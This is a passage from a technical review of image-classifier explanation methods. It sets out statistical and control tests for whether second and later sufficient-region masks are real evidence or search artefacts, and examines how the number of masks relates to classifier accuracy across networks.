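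Finding the smallest set that is sufficient at a given level is even harder than the search problems described earlier. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no fast method can reliably come close to the smallest size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking a region that a search has already found is much easier. If the decision stays the same in 95 of 100 random fills, the 95% estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

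The result depends on where the random values come from. Independent random pixels look like coloured noise, so a real region may fail only because the noise disrupts the network. Pieces of other photographs look more natural but can contain objects that compete with the original one, and a generative model may recreate the hidden object. A probability of 95% therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how the random values were chosen.

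## Testing whether a later mask shows real secondary evidence

A region can pass the preservation test because of the fill, the mask's outline or the search, and no single check rules out all of these artefacts. Nine tests together cover most of them. Eight apply to an individual photograph, and the ninth measures how often the whole procedure goes wrong on artificial images with a known answer. The scores researchers usually report for explanation masks are a poor substitute for these tests, especially from the second mask on.

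### Why the usual scores mislead

Precision, the share of a mask that lies on the labelled object, falls in later rounds partly because earlier masks leave less of the object to cover. It also doesn't measure whether the classifier uses the masked region. If a classifier uses water to recognise boats, a mask on the water still scores 0, while an artefactual mask on the hull scores 1.

Location-based measures also reward guessing the center, because photographers tend to put the object there. Phang and colleagues tested a fixed square covering the central half of every image. They scored it by cropping the image around the mask and combining the crop's size with the class probability. The square scored better than most of their trained masks. A first mask also benefits from this central placement, but later masks can't overlap it, so they have to cover other parts of the image.

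The pointing game counts a hit when the highest-valued pixel of a heat map lies on the object. Byra and Skibbe avoided it because a mask usually has no single highest pixel. They add that a mask on the object's border can score zero, like a mask slightly outside it.

Deletion curves can understate the evidence in a second region because removing it leaves the first in place. The score may hardly fall even if both regions are sufficient. The curves can be uninformative for first masks too. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps on ten ImageNet categories with ResNet-50. Random heat maps had a better (lower) deletion score, 0.45, than the paper's own masks, at 0.50, or those of the 2017 perturbation method, at 0.58.

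*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) shows that deletion tests and overlap with human masks can also rank masks differently. For a classifier of photographic composition, with labels such as "horizontal" and "vertical", deleting the regions that people had marked affected the output much more than deleting random regions of the same area. But deleting oversized masks could have a larger effect still, although they matched the human masks less well. A mask's deletion effect therefore needs to be compared with that of other masks of the same area.

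### Sufficiency at a stated threshold

The basic test runs the classifier on the new region alone and records the rank of the original category and the share of the original confidence that remains. If the full photograph scores 0.80 and the region scores 0.60, the region keeps 75% of the confidence. Passing this test rules out the possibility that the search found nothing and returned whatever was left.

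Neither number is enough on its own, as the comparison of MultEX with the graph method showed. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), which collects several sufficient regions per image, requires 90% of the original score but sets no condition on rank. Kelly and Chockler let the user set a minimum confidence, up to the full image's confidence. One should also score the fill alone, as the 2019 removal loop does.

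### Random regions and equally long searches

The next test copies the mask's outline to random places in the unused part of the image and scores each copy. If many copies reach the threshold, the outline or the fill probably produces the decision, and the region's content matters little. If few do, we can rule out that any patch of this size and shape would have worked.

Carter and colleagues made a similar comparison in their overinterpretation study, but their random sets matched the selected pixels only in number, not in arrangement.

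A mask can fail this test even when its evidence is real. If a lake fills half the photograph, any patch of water may be enough for the model to predict "boat", so the mask's position doesn't matter. Scoring the same mask shape on photographs without water would distinguish this case from one where the outline itself affects the score.

Random regions are still too easy to beat, because the search chose its region for its high score and nobody chose the random ones. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, show how much this selection can matter. They took the region that a heat map highlighted in a brain scan and compared its average brightness with the same region in a healthy person's scan. For a scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00, which wrongly suggested a real difference. Their corrected p-value was 0.43. It is

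p = P(|T| ≥ |T_observed|, given that the network selects the same region)

where T is the difference in brightness and the probability assumes that there is no true difference. The condition restricts the comparison to scans in which the network would have highlighted the same place.

This correction requires normally distributed noise of known size. It also tests whether the pixels differ from those in a reference scan, not whether the classifier can use them. A more direct method for mask searches is to repeat the search on images that contain nothing to find:

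1. Choose 19 photographs that show neither the category nor its usual surroundings.
2. In each one, block the same area that the earlier masks cover in the original.
3. Search for the original category with the same mask size, number of steps and number of restarts.
4. Compare the best score from each photograph with the score of the later mask.

If the later mask is only an artefact and the photographs are comparable, its score has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 controls, so doing so gives a p-value of 0.05. If b controls score at least as high, the p-value is (b + 1)/20. A pass is evidence against the possibility that a search this long would find an equally good mask in any comparable photograph.

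The controls need to be chosen carefully. If some of them show lakes, the search may find water there and score highly for "boat", so a genuine mask on water would fail the test. Blocking the same area in the controls matters because the edges of earlier masks can help the search.

### The same search for a wrong label

Gupta et al. (NeurIPS 2022) compare a mask to a proof that the classifier gives an image a certain label. In logic, a proof system is *complete* if it can prove every true statement and *sound* if it can't prove a false one. The preservation test checks only completeness. To check soundness, one runs the same search for a label the classifier rejects.

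One network gave a photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 1 in 100,000 for "frog". A search that penalized rough masks still found a "frog" mask with an average score of 0.71, compared with about 0.90 for the "bird" mask.

These averages cover all mask sizes. The program keeps the s highest-ranked pixels, turns the rest grey and records the probability of the label, then averages over every s from one pixel to the whole image. Call this average g and the probability for the full image f. Apart from small floors that stop tiny probabilities from dominating, the two scores are

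completeness = min(g/f, 1)

soundness = min(f/g, 1)

A mask is incomplete if it understates the classifier's support for a label and unsound if it overstates it. In one example, ResNet-50 gives a photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". Gupta and colleagues searched for both labels with a weak and a strong smoothness penalty:

| | g for "desk" | Completeness for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Soundness for "desktop computer" |
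|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Strong penalty | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

The weak penalty gives a slightly better mask for "desk" but also more than doubles the apparent support for "desktop computer". The pattern held across 1,000 images from the ten categories. The stronger penalty raised average worst-case soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84.

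A linear classifier shows why restricting the mask's shape helps. Its input is a row of eight patches that contribute +2, −1, +2, −1, +2, −1, +2 and −1, and it outputs "yes" if the visible patches add up to more than zero and "no" if they add up to less. The full row adds up to +4, so the output is "yes", but the four negative patches alone add up to −4 and form a perfect mask for "no". If a mask has to be an unbroken run of four patches, every mask adds up to +2, so no mask gives "no". Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers whose inputs are in random order. The runs have to be long enough, since a single negative patch would still give "no", so very small later masks are more suspect than larger ones.

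A method can also score well on soundness simply because it doesn't look for evidence for the wrong labels. The network that Phang and colleagues trained to draw masks doesn't receive a label, so it gives the same mask for every label, and it matched Gupta and colleagues' soundness of 0.84. When Gupta and colleagues used their own mask for the correct label as the mask for every label, their soundness rose sharply. Random heat maps reached a soundness of 0.69, with a completeness of 0.38. A fair test has to search for masks that support the wrong labels as thoroughly as it searches for masks that support the right one.

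A later mask can be tested by blocking the area of the earlier masks and searching the rest of the same photograph for masks that support several labels that don't apply to it. The later mask passes if it scores higher than the best mask for each of these wrong labels. A pass rules out the possibility that the search could have justified almost any label from this part of the image. Unlike the search on control images, which changes the photograph, this test changes only the label, so the textures and edges of the original are still present.

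The test can fail when an image contains several valid objects. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of an elephant and a zebra 0.95 for "elephant" and 0.02 for "zebra". The elephant suppresses the zebra's score because softmax values must add up to 1. A mask that shows only the zebra might score 0.90 for "zebra", but its soundness would be about 0.02, as low as an artefact's, even though the zebra is in the image. Gupta and colleagues restrict their definition to images with one label and leave the extension to future work.

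A person can choose wrong labels for objects that are clearly absent. This avoids the zebra problem, but context evidence raises a subtler one. If the classifier has learned from safari photographs that zebras often appear near elephants, a later "elephant" mask on the zebra may show real evidence for the elephant, even if a "zebra" mask scores higher in the same place.

### Other fills and other starts

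One can test the fill by keeping the mask fixed and trying different kinds of fill, such as the average colour, a blurred copy and pieces of other photographs. The mask passes if it meets the threshold with each of them. This avoids calling a region sufficient when it is sufficient only with one particular fill. Current work often omits this check. For example, Kelly and colleagues (September 2026) define a sufficient region using a single predefined masking value.

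Varying the fill during the search also helps. Gupta and colleagues optimised some masks against grey and others against randomly chosen training photographs, then tested both on grey. The masks optimised against photographs did better, with a completeness of 0.84 compared with 0.64. A good procedure would vary the fill during the search and reserve at least one kind of fill for the test. Because another photograph can contain a competing object, one should use about 20 photographs and report how many preserve the decision.

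The next check is to repeat the search from other random starts, keeping the earlier masks fixed. If most restarts end at the same region, its position doesn't depend on one particular start. If they don't, the image may still contain several real regions, as Byra and Skibbe's first masks suggested, and each result needs to be tested separately.

A search without random starts has to be repeated by changing part of the method. Kawano and colleagues changed how their program splits the image. Carter and colleagues ran two versions of backward selection on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The two versions selected pixels in different places, but both sets were sufficient for the prediction, so neither is the only evidence for it.

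Repetition across photographs is also informative. Kawano and colleagues computed regions separately for several pictures of great grey owls, and the left or right side of the face kept appearing. In pictures of ladybugs, the regions repeatedly showed black dots on red. Separate searches are unlikely to keep finding the same body part by accident, although an effect of the fill or the outline could recur.

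### A separately trained copy

The transfer test runs the masked image through a second network trained with the same design and data but different starting weights. If the second network gives the same category, the region doesn't depend on a quirk of one network. The fill test is still necessary because two networks can react to black pixels in the same way.

A failure to transfer is harder to interpret because the mask explains one particular classifier. That classifier may have learned a real pattern that its copy did not, as Carter and colleagues argue for CIFAR-10. We should therefore report the transfer result with the mask, but not use it to decide whether to accept the mask.

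### Removing the regions together

The tests so far, apart from the comparisons of deletion curves, show the region surrounded by fill. Joint deletion tests it in an otherwise intact photograph. Write x − S for the image with region S hidden. For a second region, measure

d₂ = f(x − S₁) − f(x − S₁ − S₂)

and compare it with the drop after hiding S₁ and a random region shaped like S₂. A larger drop for S₂ means that the region supports the decision when the first is missing. This rules out the conclusion that S₂ works only in a nearly empty image.

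The four-patch classifier shows why the first region has to be hidden too. Hiding {c, d} alone lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.91. When {a, b} is already hidden, hiding {c, d} lowers it from 0.91 to 0.3. Chockler and colleagues use similar reasoning for their responsibility measure.

With more than two regions, hiding them one after another can miss real evidence. Suppose an image has three regions, any one of which keeps the score at 0.9, and without all three the score is 0.1. After the first and second are hidden, the third still keeps the score at 0.9, so d₂ is 0 even though the second region is as good as the others. Hiding all three and then restoring only the second shows its contribution, because the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

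The random comparison is necessary because holes alone can change a label. Kawano and colleagues hid all the regions they had found in each of four owl photographs, and ResNet-101 gave four different wrong labels. They saw no clear trend in the new labels across their examples. Without a test using random holes of the same size, we can't tell how much of the change came from hiding the owl.

### Images with planted features

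None of these tests reveals how often the whole procedure gives a wrong answer, because nobody knows the right answer for a real photograph. Researchers have built several kinds of images for which they do:

- *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses synthetic images with separate outlines for the object and for the features that distinguish its category, so a heat map can't score well just by covering the object.
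- *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) controls what the model relies on by changing the training data, and tests ten heat-map methods in seven settings. Some settings involve several regions at once, as when a network recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove.
- *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) trains a network to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, then checks whether explanation methods find the trigger.

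A test for sequences of masks would need images with several features, each sufficient alone for the prediction. One could train a network on images whose label depends on a red square or a blue disc, include many examples with only one of them, and add a green triangle unrelated to the label. In an image with all three shapes, the first two rounds should find the square and the disc, and the third should produce no accepted mask. Over many such images, the experimenter can count how many planted features the procedure misses and how many false ones it accepts.

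*AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a trained network may not use the features its designers planted. Showing the network each shape alone on varied backgrounds would reveal whether that shape is sufficient, but the network could still have learned other cues. *AttributionLab* therefore sets the network's workings by hand. This makes it more certain which features the network uses, but the network is much simpler, so error rates from either kind of test may not carry over to photographs.

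### Three masks for a boat

In an invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a confidence of 0.90 for "boat", and a program set to run three rounds returns three masks. To meet the threshold, a mask must keep "boat" as the top category with at least 60% of the original confidence, or 0.54. The search used a blurred fill, and "boat" is the top category for all three masks.

| | Mask 1: hull and mast | Mask 2: water | Mask 3: strip along the sail |
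|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the blurred fill | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Random copies that reach 0.54 (of 19) | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Control searches that score at least as high (of 19) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Best score for an absent object's label | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Lowest score with the other fills | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Restarts that end in the same place (of 5) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Score from a separately trained copy | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
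| Drop when hidden after the earlier masks | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Drop for a random region instead | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Share of the mask on the boat | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The hull and mast pass every test, and so does the water, although only 3% of the water mask lies on the boat. Hiding the boat mask leaves a score of 0.78, and hiding the water as well reduces it to 0.35, so the water is context evidence that can support the decision when the hull and mast are missing. These tests can't show whether a boat classifier should use water.

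The strip along the sail passes the sufficiency test and narrowly beats the wrong labels. But seven copies of its shape placed elsewhere in the photograph also reach the threshold, so its outline probably matters more than its content. Four of the 19 control searches do at least as well, which gives a p-value of (4 + 1)/20 = 0.25. With a different fill, the strip's score falls to 0.09. The strip is an artefact, but ranking by overlap with the boat would have placed it above the water.

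### When to stop

The example suggests a rule that depends on the evidence instead of a fixed number of rounds:

1. Before each round, hide all accepted regions and run the classifier on the rest. If the rest fails the threshold, allow one last round.
2. Search from several starts and keep the mask with the highest score.
3. Accept it only if it passes the sufficiency, random-region, control-search, wrong-label and fill tests.
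4. At the first failure, discard the mask and stop.

In the boat photograph, the score of 0.35 after two masks would have made the third round the last. That round is worth running because real classifiers aren't monotonic, so the rest of the image may still contain a sufficient region. Discarding the failed mask matters if someone later resumes the search, because an overlap penalty would otherwise keep new masks away from pixels that no accepted region uses.

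This rule doesn't accept or reject a mask based on restarts, transfer or joint deletion. A region that fails to transfer may still be real evidence for the classifier under study. If a region fails joint deletion, the classifier may be able to use it only when little else is visible, and this should be reported with the result.

Stopping at the first failure also limits false masks. An artefact can be accepted only if the first one in the sequence passes, and with 19 comparable controls the chance of that is at most 1 in 20. Testing three artefacts independently and keeping every one that passed would raise the chance of at least one error to about 14%. The 1 in 20 limit applies to each image, so a study of 1,000 photographs could still contain up to about 50 with a false mask. The rule can also stop too early if a real region fails a test.

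The control searches take the most time. At three minutes per mask, Byra and Skibbe's coordinate network would need almost an hour for the 19 controls in each round. Kawano and colleagues' removal search takes seconds per image, so it would run the same controls in a few minutes. For a large dataset, one could run the full procedure on a random sample and report the share of later masks that pass.

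### What published studies have tested

Studies that find several masks per image usually test sufficiency, but Byra and Skibbe report only object overlap for their later masks. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* also tests sufficiency, using one blurred fill. Kawano and colleagues test joint deletion as part of their search, which continues until hiding all the regions changes the category, but they don't compare the result with random deletions. They also repeated whole sequences with other ways of splitting the image. Shitole and colleagues searched for multiple regions with both black and blurred fills. Their results show that the fill affects what the search finds, but they don't show whether a given region remains sufficient when the fill changes.

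The other evidence comes mostly from single masks or heat maps. Carter and colleagues used one subset per image for their random-pixel and transfer tests, although their method can find several. Miwa and colleagues correct for selection in one region at a time. Gupta and colleagues measured soundness for one mask per label. They also learned two and four masks for the same label, keeping them as separate as possible, but they show only the resulting maps. The closest precedent for planted features is an experiment by Ross and colleagues, who used 5 × 5 images with two independent rules and retrained the classifier in every round.

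No published study appears to have run the wrong-label test or equally long control searches on the second and later masks of a fixed image classifier. The share of these masks that are artefacts is therefore unknown, even for ResNet-50.

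## What the number of masks says about a classifier

The number of masks found in an image predicts whether the classifier labelled it correctly. This is indirect evidence that later masks carry some information, because we wouldn't expect the number to predict correctness if those masks were all accidents of the search. However, the reason it does is less clear than it seems.

### More regions, higher accuracy

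Kawano and colleagues ran their removal loop on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-101 and grouped the images by the number of disjoint regions it found:

| Regions found | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (%) | 53.8 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 93.7 |

The loop doesn't use the correct labels. It looks for regions that preserve whatever category the network predicted, right or wrong.

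About two thirds of the rise in accuracy comes between one region and two. This may be because the loop searches for a second region only if the category stays the same after it hides the first. A count of one therefore means that hiding a single region changed the decision. Predictions that don't change are much more often right, and that would be true even if the second region were an artefact. A useful control would hide a random region of the same shape instead. If an unchanged category predicted accuracy equally well in that test, the search would add nothing.

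The rise in accuracy at higher region counts depends on the fill. The table shows results for the average-colour fill. With white, black or random fills, images with one region again had by far the lowest accuracy (60 to 62%), but accuracy hardly changed beyond five regions. With black, for example, it was 89.8% at five regions and 91.4% at ten or more.

The count also seems to reflect how typical an image is. Among photographs that ResNet-101 labelled "pizza", those with more than five regions included typical pizzas with tomato sauce, cheese and toppings, while those with only one region included pizzas without sauce or toppings and some photographs that did not show pizza.

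Kawano and colleagues then compared whole networks, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recent vision transformers. For each network, they averaged the number of regions over 1,000 images and compared it with accuracy on the full validation set. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both measures put the networks in the same order. Three measures of certainty correlated less strongly with accuracy: the average confidence, the entropy (how widely the probabilities spread over the categories) and the margin between the top two categories. Confidence and margin correlated well with accuracy for most of the convolutional networks, but less well once transformers were included.

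The number of masks was also nearly the same on training images as on new ones, whereas networks are overconfident on images they were trained on. Kawano and colleagues therefore suggest using this number to choose between models without labelled test data.

On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths, the correlation was 0.92 for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. This is less surprising, because a severe distortion can both remove evidence from the image and lower accuracy.

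### The multi-view theory

The study grew out of a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose example of the car with headlights, wheels and windows appeared at the start of this report. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, they ask why averaging several networks improves accuracy when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

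The simplest case has two classes with two features each, called views. Both views of the correct class appear in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the remaining 10%. A network quickly learns one view per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Those images then contribute almost nothing to further learning. The network memorises the other 10% from their noise, so it reaches 100% accuracy in training but only 90% on new images.

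Which view a network learns depends on its random start. If each view is equally likely, the chance that ten networks all learn the same view of a class is about 1 in 500, so their average almost always covers both. A single network can also learn both views by distillation, training to match the averaged output instead of the labels. Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a small convolutional network on artificial data. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of tiny photographs, a single ResNet-34 averaged 71.7% accuracy, ten together reached 76.9%, and a distilled one reached 73.7%.

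The regions found in photographs only partly match the theory. Regions for different photographs of one class often show the same feature, which supports it. Besides the cats' eyes and ears, Kawano and colleagues repeatedly found part of a muscular leg for "sorrel", a brown horse.

But a view is a feature shared by many images of a class, while a region belongs to one image and one network. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly related. The theory also predicts that an ordinary network like ResNet-101 learns only one view per class, yet ResNet-101 often has several regions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which models each view as occupying several separate patches of an image. A network that has learned to detect only cats' eyes could have one sufficient region on the left eye and another on the right, so the number of regions need not equal the number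 of views.

### What else can raise the count

An image has room for more non-overlapping masks when each mask is smaller. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to find one sufficient region per image for 15 networks. A region counted as sufficient if it preserved the network's top category. The regions covered 5.4% of the image on average for EVA Giant, a transformer with about a billion parameters, and 25% for Inception-ResNet V2, an older convolutional network. At those sizes, 18 disjoint regions would fit into an image for EVA Giant and four for Inception-ResNet V2. EVA Giant was also more accurate, at 89% against 81% on 500 images. Region size alone could therefore produce a correlation between the number of masks and accuracy.

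Region size may also matter within a single network. Kelly and colleagues estimate that regions for wrong predictions were larger than those for correct ones by 2.6% of the image. Carter and colleagues found smaller regions for wrong predictions in their overinterpretation study, which required a region to reach a fixed confidence, so even the direction of the difference may depend on how a region is defined. One way to control for size is to fix the area, for example by counting how many disjoint regions of exactly 5% of the image are sufficient for the prediction.

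Small regions may also indicate a weakness in the classifier. Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suspect overfitting because they classify images from so little information. Kawano and colleagues would expect the same networks to have many regions and would take that as a good sign. The networks' high accuracy on validation images is evidence against ordinary overfitting, but they may still rely on patterns that are useful only in ImageNet.

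Confident predictions will also tend to have more regions. If "pizza" leads the next category by 0.95 to 0.02, a region can lose most of the score and still keep the top category, whereas if it leads by 0.40 to 0.35, almost any loss changes the decision. Confident predictions are also more often right. The 2024 version of Kawano and colleagues' study compares the count with confidence across networks, but not across images. Grouping images by confidence and then by number of regions would show whether the count helps predict correctness beyond what confidence already predicts.

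Networks also differ in how accurate they remain when pixels are hidden. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment that removed a random half of each image. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, kept 70% accuracy, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. A network that fails whenever many parts of an image are hidden will have few sufficient regions, however many features it has learned. Before comparing counts, one should measure each network's accuracy with random patches hidden by the same fill.

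The number of masks also depends on the size of the object. A cat that fills the frame has room for more regions than a cat in the distance, and it is probably easier to recognise. Pasting the same cat at several sizes onto one background would separate the two effects. Repeated objects can also raise the count, because each berry in a basket of strawberries can give a separate region. Counting groups of similar-looking regions would come closer to the number of different features.

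None of these controls would show whether the evidence is good. For a photograph labelled "leaf beetle", some of Kawano and colleagues' regions contained only background. Such a region counts the same as one on the beetle, and if beetles usually appear on similar leaves, both kinds of region may accompany correct predictions.

### Combining parts or treating them as alternatives

Two networks can classify partly hidden objects equally well for different reasons. One may add up evidence from many parts, so losing one part lowers the score only a little. Another may need a few particular parts together, but any of several such combinations may be enough, so it can use another combination when a part is missing. Jiang and colleagues call the first behaviour compositional and the second disjunctive.

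They compared 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using the beam search on a 7 × 7 grid with a blurred fill and a beam width of 5. A region had to keep 90% of the original confidence, and regions could overlap. They then deleted patches from each region one at a time and counted the partial regions that still kept at least half of the original confidence. These are the averages per image for eight of the networks:

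| Network | Regions | Patches per region | Partial regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50 with newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

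Jiang and colleagues conclude that ordinary transformers and ConvNeXt are compositional, while older convolutional networks and distilled transformers are more disjunctive. The number of partial regions supports this, but the number of full regions fits less well. VGG19 and ResNet-50 have fewer full regions than any of the transformers, although a disjunctive network should have many alternatives.

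The averages for partial regions can also mislead, and medians would be more informative. A region of eight patches has only 254 smaller parts, but Swin-T averages about 800 partial regions for each full one. Unless the program counts the same part more than once, a minority of images with much larger regions must account for most of the total.

A more controlled experiment by Jiang and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained versions of ConvNeXt that differed in normalisation, the step that rescales values inside the network. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, rescales across channels, whereas batch normalisation, common in older convolutional networks, rescales each channel separately. Switching from layer to batch normalisation lowered the number of partial regions from 3,090 to 673, but the number of full regions stayed at 9.3 and their size hardly changed (6.6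 and 6.5 patches). Swin-T showed a similar drop in partial regions. So networks with the same number of masks can respond very differently when part of a mask is missing.

Distillation raised the number of regions from 9.0 to 10.2 for DeiT-S and from 7.9 to 10.1 for another transformer, PiT-S. The multi-view theory would predict this increase if distillation teaches a network additional views. But the teacher was a convolutional network, not an average of several networks. The regions also became smaller, which could explain the increase.

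The same data can be used to check whether the count helps in choosing a model. Newer training methods raised both ResNet-50's accuracy (from 76% to 80%) and its number of regions, as Kawano and colleagues would expect. But across all 13 networks, the rank correlation between accuracy and number of regions is only about 0.56, and it falls to about 0.28 without the two least accurate networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50. Nest-T, a transformer, is more accurate than the retrained ResNet-50 (81.5% against 80.0%) but has fewer regions (7.2 against 11.0).

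These regions follow a different definition from Kawano and colleagues', so the result doesn't refute the correlation of 0.93. But their comparison ranged from AlexNet to modern transformers, and networks improved in many ways over that period. The other 11 networks here lie between 79.8% and 82.1%, which is closer to the range people usually choose from.

### Thousands of explanations, or about ten

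When Chockler and colleagues object to thousands of explanations per image, they are counting Jiang and colleagues' partial regions, which by definition fall short of the 90% threshold. The number of regions that meet the threshold averages between 7 and 13.

Chockler and colleagues also object that a different category may score higher on a region. This applies strongly to partial regions, which need only half of the original confidence. When Jiang and colleagues set hidden pixels to zero instead of blurring them, the average number of partial regions fell from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T. Both still had more than ResNet-50, at 234, so the change affected the direction of the finding less than its size. For full regions, however, ConvNeXt-T had more than Swin-T with blur (10.3 against 8.9) but fewer with zeros (9.4 against 10.0).

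The threshold can also reverse the order of two classifiers. When a region only has to keep the top category, MultEX finds an average of 4.3 disjoint regions for ConvNeXt-Large, 3.4 for ResNet-50 and 1.5 for a vision transformer. When it also has to keep 90% of the confidence, the averages are 1.2, 1.7 and 1.1. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt makes decisions much like ResNet-50 and unlike the transformer, whereas Jiang and colleagues group ConvNeXt with the transformers. MultEX's counts could support either view, because ConvNeXt's average is closer to ResNet-50's under the first threshold and to the transformer's under the second.

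Overlap makes an even larger difference. VGG19 averaged 6.9 regions in Jiang and colleagues' study but about 1.25 when Chockler and colleagues ran the graph method without overlap, although both studies used a 7 × 7 grid and the 90% threshold. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* keeps that threshold but replaces the grid squares with groups of similar pixels, which could also change the count. Counts are comparable only if the studies use the same threshold, fill, overlap limit and definition of a region, and preferably the same search program and images.

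No such comparison appears to exist for the largest recent vision models. Kelly and colleagues measured one region per image for EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, and propose extending the work to multiple regions. Different networks' regions overlapped little on average, with Dice coefficients between 0.14 and 0.30 for the best network of each type. On one photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152's region shared no pixels with another network's. Different networks can therefore rely on different parts of the same photograph, but it is unknown how many of those parts would each be enough on its own for any one of the newer models.
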